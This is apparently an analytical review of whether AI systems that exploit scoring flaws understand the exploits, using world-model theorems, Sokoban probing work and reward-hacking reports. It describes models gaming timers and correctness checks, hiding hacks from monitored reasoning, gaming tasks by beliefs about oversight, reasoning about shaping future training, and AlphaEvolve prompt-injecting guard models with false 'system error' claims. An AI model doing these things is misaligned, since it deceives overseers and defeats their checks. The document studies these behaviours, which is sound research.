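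*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on failure at every goal with a limit on average regret, and proves that some tasks require memory. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening after one history and a 20% chance after another, and the agent's latest observation is the same in both. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories has to bet the same way after each. Averaged over the two, it wins 50% of its bets, when it could have won 80%. Its regret, the fraction of achievable wins it misses, is 37.5%, so an agent with much lower regret must remember which history occurred.

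Simple bets reveal only which outcome the agent treats as more likely. An agent that bets on the clock slowing down might put the chance at 60% or 99%. Nayebi shows that an observer can recover the probability by offering a choice between that bet and lotteries with various known chances of winning. The agent should switch to the lottery when the lottery's chance of winning exceeds the probability that the clock will slow down.

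Nayebi stresses that the knowledge an agent needs depends on the tasks it faces. An agent need not make a distinction that none of its tasks depends on. The proofs therefore require tests in which the correct answer is clear and varies, because otherwise an agent that always gave the same answer could do very well.

### Applying the theorems to the timer program

The evolved timer programs always give the same answer. Selection scored them with one wiring and one goal, and method B was always best. None of the theorems requires such a program to contain more than a preference for B, which is at most one bit of information.

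Suppose instead that engineers keep changing the wiring and tell the program about each change in advance. B scores 1.2 when the power supply is shared and 0.8 when the wiring is reversed, while A always scores 1.0. If the supply is shared with probability q and the wiring is reversed otherwise, B averages 0.8 + 0.4q, so the program should switch from A to B when q passes one half. If B scored only 0.6 with reversed wiring, the program should switch when q passes two thirds. A program that switched at the right point for any such mixture, without retraining, would have to contain information about how each wiring affects its score.

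Engineers could also set goals about the clock itself, such as making it run slowly for three runs and accurately for the next two. If an agent were good at a wide range of such goals, an observer could recover the effect of B exactly, because the error bound is zero for a transition that always happens. The evolved programs can't attempt these goals because their only inputs are lists.

The case reports and the theorems are therefore compatible. Layzell's NOT gate, Thompson's tone circuit and the hairworms' control of mantids all failed when their surroundings changed. These failures don't prove that the circuits and worms lacked a model of the causal links they exploited, because Richens and Everitt's theorem requires that the agent be given a description of the change, which nobody could give to a circuit or a worm.

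Continued selection would adapt a population of timer programs to new wiring, but the low scores along the way count as regret, so the population doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either.

In many practical cases, an agent copes with some changes to its environment but not all. A program that follows a warning light can cope with two wirings by using a separate rule for each. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with a limited set of changes to have some causal knowledge, though less than a full model. An exploit that keeps working after many changes is therefore better evidence of causal knowledge than one that keeps working after a few, especially if training included none of those changes.

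The theorems support a narrower version of the claim that ignorance makes an agent safe, namely that an agent with no information about a link probably can't keep exploiting it through many changes without retraining. Even this is partly an extrapolation, because Richens and Everitt exclude decisions that influence the environment, and Richens and colleagues vary the goals but not the environment. The narrower claim also gives little reassurance when the link doesn't change. A building's wiring may stay the same for decades, and an exploit that works only with that wiring can do harm throughout that time.

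### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's claim that every successful regulator must be a model of its system seems very broad. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states their theorem more exactly. Among the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest must be a "homomorphic image" of the system. This means roughly that each state of the system corresponds to one response, though several states may share a response. For example, a heating controller might turn the heating on in every cold state and off in every warm one.

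Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that such a regulator has a deterministic policy. That policy could take the same action in every state, which they don't regard as meaningful evidence of a model. For further discussion, they refer to a 2021 post by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher.

In the timer example, a program that always uses B always scores 1.2 and a program that always uses A always scores 1.0, so both outcomes are perfectly predictable. Both programs are as simple as a regulator can be, so both count as models of their environment, although only one of them exploits the clock.

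The original theorem also assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state. The version by Virgo and colleagues instead allows for agents that sense only part of their surroundings and update their beliefs. But an outside observer attributes these beliefs to the agent, and can attribute beliefs even to a doorstop.

The newer theorems are much more informative because they apply only to agents that can achieve a varied set of goals, which rules out a doorstop, and because the model that an observer recovers must match the real environment to within a stated error. Richens and colleagues draw a similar contrast with classical theorems in decision theory, which can assign beliefs and preferences to an agent that acts at random. Such beliefs need not reflect anything the agent has learned.

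### From a recoverable model to a model in use

Recovering an accurate world model from an agent's behaviour does not establish that the agent uses that model. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model. It doesn't show that the agent plans with the model, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

An agent could in principle pass the test with a look-up table. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. With 25 bets for each combination, an observer could estimate every transition probability from a table of 50,000 first moves. The agent would also need instructions for returning to each state between tries.

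No single entry in this table represents a probability. Changing one entry would change the agent's response to only one goal. To make the agent behave as though B sped up the clock, an engineer would have to find all the entries that concern B and the clock and change them consistently. The agent never uses those entries together, though someone could still call the set a representation.

A real agent is unlikely to work this way, because training would have to fill in each entry separately. If an agent succeeds at goals very different from those in its training, an internal model that it uses for many purposes is a much better explanation. But this argument relies on facts about the agent's training and size, which the theorems can't supply because they hold for any training method and architecture.

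Richens and colleagues note that a network's policy is a function of its internal activity, so the activity must encode whatever an observer can recover from the policy. This gives researchers a good reason to look for a model inside a capable network, but they still have to edit that model and observe the network's behaviour to find out whether the network uses it.

Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test risks circular reasoning. They argue that requiring an agent to adapt properly when someone edits its model is close to assuming that it already has a causal model. The warning seems too strong when an experimenter makes the edits and observes the results, because the agent might fail to adapt. It is more justified if researchers see the agent adapt to a few edits and assume that it would adapt to the rest.

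Recovering a model from behaviour can also miss knowledge that the agent has. An agent may have learned an accurate model but plan so badly with it that its behaviour doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. For example, an agent that does badly at goals involving an outside clock may still know how the clock works. A probe might still detect this knowledge.

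## What trained networks represent when they exploit something

Researchers have used probes to find knowledge that nobody built into an agent. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make a level impossible to finish, so looking ahead helps. Other researchers had noticed that the agent did better with extra time to compute before moving, which could have come from planning or from a large stock of rules of thumb.

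### Plans inside a model-free agent

Each of the network's three main layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to decode from these numbers the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Both depend on future moves, so the researchers could label the examples only after an episode had ended. Each probe had just 160 weights, too few to work out a plan on its own, and probes that received the board instead of these numbers did far worse.

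Together, the decoded directions form paths from boxes to targets, and these paths change as the network computes. The network may start with an obvious route, then replace it with a longer one when the first turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, its plans became more accurate during the wait. The network appeared to extend several paths at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

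To test whether these plans controlled the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then edited its internal activity, adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with randomly generated probes.

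| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes' success varied widely, and some worked quite often, perhaps because almost any disturbance near the short route can make the agent avoid it. The trained probes still did much better, and their effects matched what the states were thought to represent. For example, changing the planned direction of a box changed where the agent pushed it. The plans also emerged in training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra time to compute. Among copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps, those with easily decoded plans were also the ones that had this ability.

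The plans predict where the agent's pushes will take the boxes, and the boxes' positions determine its score. The agent therefore represents the intended link between its actions and its score. This shows that model-free training can produce a model of things the agent observes. The result fits the theorems in the last section, because each level has a new layout and a fixed routine would fail on most of them. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in one other game and one other type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

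### Links that the agent cannot observe

The Sokoban agent can learn what its pushes do because it sees the whole board and the effect of every push, but it could not learn about a hidden causal link this way. Suppose certain pushes happened to slow a clock outside the game and so raised the agent's score. Training would favour those pushes, and the agent might plan them several moves ahead. A probe could then find the pushes in the agent's plan without finding any representation of the clock.

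Nobody seems to have decoded a link of this kind from a network and edited it as Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban plans. A network that learns only from its score may not represent the link at all, as in the timer example. But language models are trained on text about clocks, test software and graders before anyone trains them on a score. They could therefore represent an outside link that they never observe, which makes them better candidates for this experiment.

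### Exploits in programs written by language models

In several recent systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the model receives the best ones as starting points for new versions. The finished program is separate from the model that wrote it, so the model may represent why the program scores well even if nothing in the program does.

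*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes formulas that clearly did not represent the causal link they exploited. Mathematicians wanted a formula that would assign a rank to each stage in a procedure for simplifying a geometric shape, with the rank falling as the shape became simpler. In the first few runs, some formulas exploited a number that the researchers had accidentally left in the data, a count of certain by-products of the procedure so far. This count rises as the procedure goes on, so subtracting it makes the rank fall whether or not the shape is any simpler. These formulas are just arithmetic and contain nothing about how they are scored. The model that proposed them may or may not have represented why they would work.

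In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Sakana claimed that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that they avoided the check for correct answers by exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluation code. Sakana acknowledged the flaw in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

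A kernel that skips most of its work is very fast, so a score based on speed strongly favours it if the correctness check misses it. A model could have written such a kernel by mistake and selection would have kept it, or the model could have understood the flaw in the check and written the kernel on purpose. The finished code doesn't show which happened.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning on a similar task and encountered a flaw much like the slow clock in the timer example. A graphics chip can process several queues of instructions, called streams, at once, but the benchmark timed only the main one. The model learned to write programs that moved work to other streams, so the clock stopped before the work was finished. In an early version, 82 of 250 programs did this, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. After the researchers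 made the clock wait for every stream and closed other loopholes, the average speedup was 3.12-fold and the median was 1.42-fold.

Some other programs returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check read the answer, after the timer had stopped. This looks deliberate, since the placeholder has to pass for a finished answer. But programmers often postpone calculations for legitimate reasons and use extra streams to speed programs up, so a language model could have copied either technique from ordinary code. Training could then have reinforced it because the timing was flawed.

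CUDA-L1 offers a way to investigate this, because each prompt contains two earlier programs with their scores, and the model has to explain which performed better and why before it writes a new one. Researchers could check whether the model attributes the higher scores of programs with extra streams to faster computation or to work that the timer doesn't measure. A model that attributed them to faster computation would be exploiting the timer on the basis of a false theory, much as some students in the wheel experiment improved their wheels with incomplete theories of how they worked.

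Li, Wang and colleagues also used a second model to judge whether a program with a sudden jump in score was cheating, and gave that model the three most similar cases from a database of known exploits. A language model may well recognise an exploit with that much help, so the second model's judgement is weak evidence that the model that wrote the program had recognised it too.

Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the score of a training run at the AI company Poolside rose by 20% over a weekend on a coding benchmark, to about 64%, without a similar rise on other benchmarks. This led to the discovery of another exploit. The files for each task still contained the project's version history, where a model may be able to look up the solution. Programmers often consult a project's history, so this behaviour could also begin as an ordinary habit.

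### A model that named its exploit

The best evidence of knowledge comes from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Some of the exploits it describes required no knowledge, though. For example, if an evaluator checks that a function is positive by testing it at a finite number of points, the function can still be negative in the gaps between them. A search that keeps adjusting the function to raise its score can end up exploiting these gaps without any information that they exist.

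One experiment came close to separating selection from knowledge. The task was to cover an n-by-n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one uncovered square in each row and column. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve to find a method that worked for every n, but scored it only on values of n that were perfect squares, such as 25 and 36. It found programs that were optimal for perfect squares, but one of them performed inconsistently on other values. The instructions gave the model no reason to specialise in perfect squares, although the pattern for them may simply be easier to find.

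In another experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. The programs could pay to question a cheap language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The model sometimes repeated the function anyway, and the best programs became those that got it to do so fastest. Georgiev and colleagues stopped this by limiting the model to yes-or-no answers.

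A logic puzzle produced more direct evidence. Three guards stand in front of doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. A program can ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should guarantee $110, but they earned only $83 on average because cheap language models played the guards and misunderstood complicated questions.

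The system wrote in its notes that the problem was the guards' poor comprehension. Rewording the questions raised the average to $94. The system then proposed prompt injection, which means writing text that makes a language model disregard its instructions, and wrote, "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". Asking a guard to answer as if it were the truthful one earned $98, a false report of a system error earned $103, and a longer claim that the guard's instructions no longer applied earned the full $110.

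The note described the link between the wording and the guards' behaviour before the programs exploited it, which is strong evidence that the system represented the link. But each rewording earned a little more than the one before, so blind variation might have produced the same sequence. An experimenter could test how much the notes contributed by deleting them or replacing them with a false diagnosis and checking whether the search still reached $110.

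Models can also find flaws without practising on a task. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. Frontier models given only the task description could exploit the scoring of 323 tasks (16%). A model with no earlier scores on a task to learn from needs either a habit that happens to work or general knowledge of how test programs fail.

### What written reasoning can establish

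Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes describe the exploit there. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Thaman's finding that 72% of episodes of reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend) included an explicit written rationale. It also reports that exploits have come to involve more steps, and that many look premeditated.

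A model's written rationale needs the same scrutiny as a successful probe, because a model may describe a consequence without taking it into account. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes being able to explain what would happen from letting that knowledge affect the choice. It argues that some recent incidents are evidence of models that could explain the consequences but didn't let that knowledge affect what they did. Questioning a model afterwards therefore doesn't establish that it used what it knew.

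The reasoning can also be mistaken. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly conclude that its alignment is being tested, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following dangerous instructions. Such a model represents a link between its answer and its score that does not exist. By the end of training aimed at capabilities, some of the reasoning about tests was so elaborate that OpenAI found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

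Evidence that behaviour changes with a model's beliefs is more convincing. *why do models task game* reports that whether the language model DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, on how capable it thought the grader was, and on whether partial success would earn points. It concludes that such gaming is more than a crude heuristic. This is close to the kind of edit a test for representation requires, since the behaviour responds to the content of the belief. Learned rules such as "cut corners when nobody is checking" could produce some of the same results, though probably not under forms of oversight the model did not encounter in training.

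### Exploits that the reasoning leaves out

A model may represent an exploit that it doesn't mention. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that the run was small and was not part of any production model.

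Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, but the hacking continued. Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the model to mention hacks less often. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

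If the 26% increase is a fair guide to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became about 126 by the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from about 89 to 80. The model's use of hacking vocabulary fell much more than that, so it may also have begun to describe the hacks it still mentioned in blander terms.

Two changes could explain why the network stopped writing about its exploits. It may have continued to work out each exploit internally without writing down its reasoning, or it may have learned to carry out some exploits by habit, with no reasoning to write down. The penalty favours both changes, since neither produces the penalised words, but only the first involves a hidden representation of the exploit. The comparable run suggests that practice alone did not turn the exploits into habits, but the penalty could have encouraged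 the network to form them.

Researchers would need probes and edits to tell these possibilities apart, because the text alone is not enough. The Sokoban agent forms plans and acts on them without writing any text. A language model also does a great deal of computation between one word and the next, and not all of it has to appear in the text.

### Reasoning about training

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned openly, without being asked, about how its actions during training would affect later models. This link is more distant, running from an action, through its score and the resulting update, to the behaviour of a later version of the network. It extends beyond any single task, and a model could learn about it from text about machine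 learning.

In Google's run, the network exploited the scoring, but its reasoning mentioned this less and less. With GLM-5.3, the link appears in the reasoning, but it is harder to tell how much it affects the behaviour. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* also cites evidence that models sometimes adjust their behaviour because of its effect on future checkpoints (saved versions of a network), and that some describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

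Ordinary training is poorly suited to correcting this. A model gets the same score whether it gives the expected answer because it thinks the answer is right or because it is trying to avoid being changed, so the update cannot favour one reason over the other.

### Reinforced habits or the pursuit of reward

A model that understands how training works might come to pursue a high score for its own sake. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued against treating this as the default in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In Turner's view, reward is part of an update rule that strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and it does not tell an agent what to want. A policy trained to sort lists would acquire habits that sort lists. It need not care about the score, because caring about it may have played no part in the actions that training reinforced.

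The policy gradient supports this account of the mechanism, since the reward enters the formula only as a multiplier on the update. The dispute is about what the mechanism eventually produces. The habitual action is sometimes not the one that scores highest. A policy that represents how actions are scored and chooses them to raise its score can depart from habit in those cases, so it should get more reward, and training should strengthen it. Turner's account allows for this, because if thinking about the grader leads to a rewarded action, the update strengthens that thinking.

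Selection favours a policy that studies its grader if exploits gain it more tasks than the studying loses. As a rough example, suppose a policy with only honest habits solves 60% of its tasks. A second policy is equally skilled but also studies the grader, and can exploit 16% of the tasks, as in the benchmarks that Zhong and colleagues audited. If the exploitable tasks are as hard as the rest, the second policy gains the 40% of them that it would otherwise fail, which is 6.4% of all tasks. If studying the grader makes it fail another 2% of tasks, it scores 64.4%. When policies reproduce in proportion to their scores, the descendants of one such policy among 10,000 honest ones would make up half the population after about 130 rounds.

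Training can also turn exploits that follow familiar patterns into habits that require no thought about the grader. If half of the exploits are of this kind, the policy made of habits scores 63.2%, and the lead of the policy that studies the grader shrinks to 1.2 percentage points. If studying the grader lost that policy 4% of tasks instead of 2%, the policy made of habits would score higher. Understanding the score therefore helps most when the opportunities for exploits are varied and new, and least in long training on a fixed set of tasks.

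Mistakes about the grader also lower a model's score. The model in OpenAI's example would lose points by following dangerous instructions, whereas a simple habit of refusing them would have scored well.

Turner's view was also easier to defend when models rarely thought about their graders, because training cannot reinforce reasoning that never occurs. The Sokoban agent, for instance, had no way to learn what a grader was. The reports by OpenAI and MIRI show that language models now reason about their graders, so training can strengthen that reasoning whenever it leads to a higher score. This makes reward-seeking more likely than it was, but doesn't show that it will displace everything else a model has learned.

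A model that understands its grader may use that knowledge to complete its assigned task, or it may treat the task as a means to a high score. The behaviour of DeepSeek v4 Pro is compatible with both, and with a large collection of habits that each apply under a particular kind of oversight. An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by telling a model, without retraining it, that the grader now rewards a behaviour that is useless to the user and has never earned the model points. A model that aims at the score should adopt the behaviour as soon as it believes this, whereas one that aims to complete the task or follows old habits should not.
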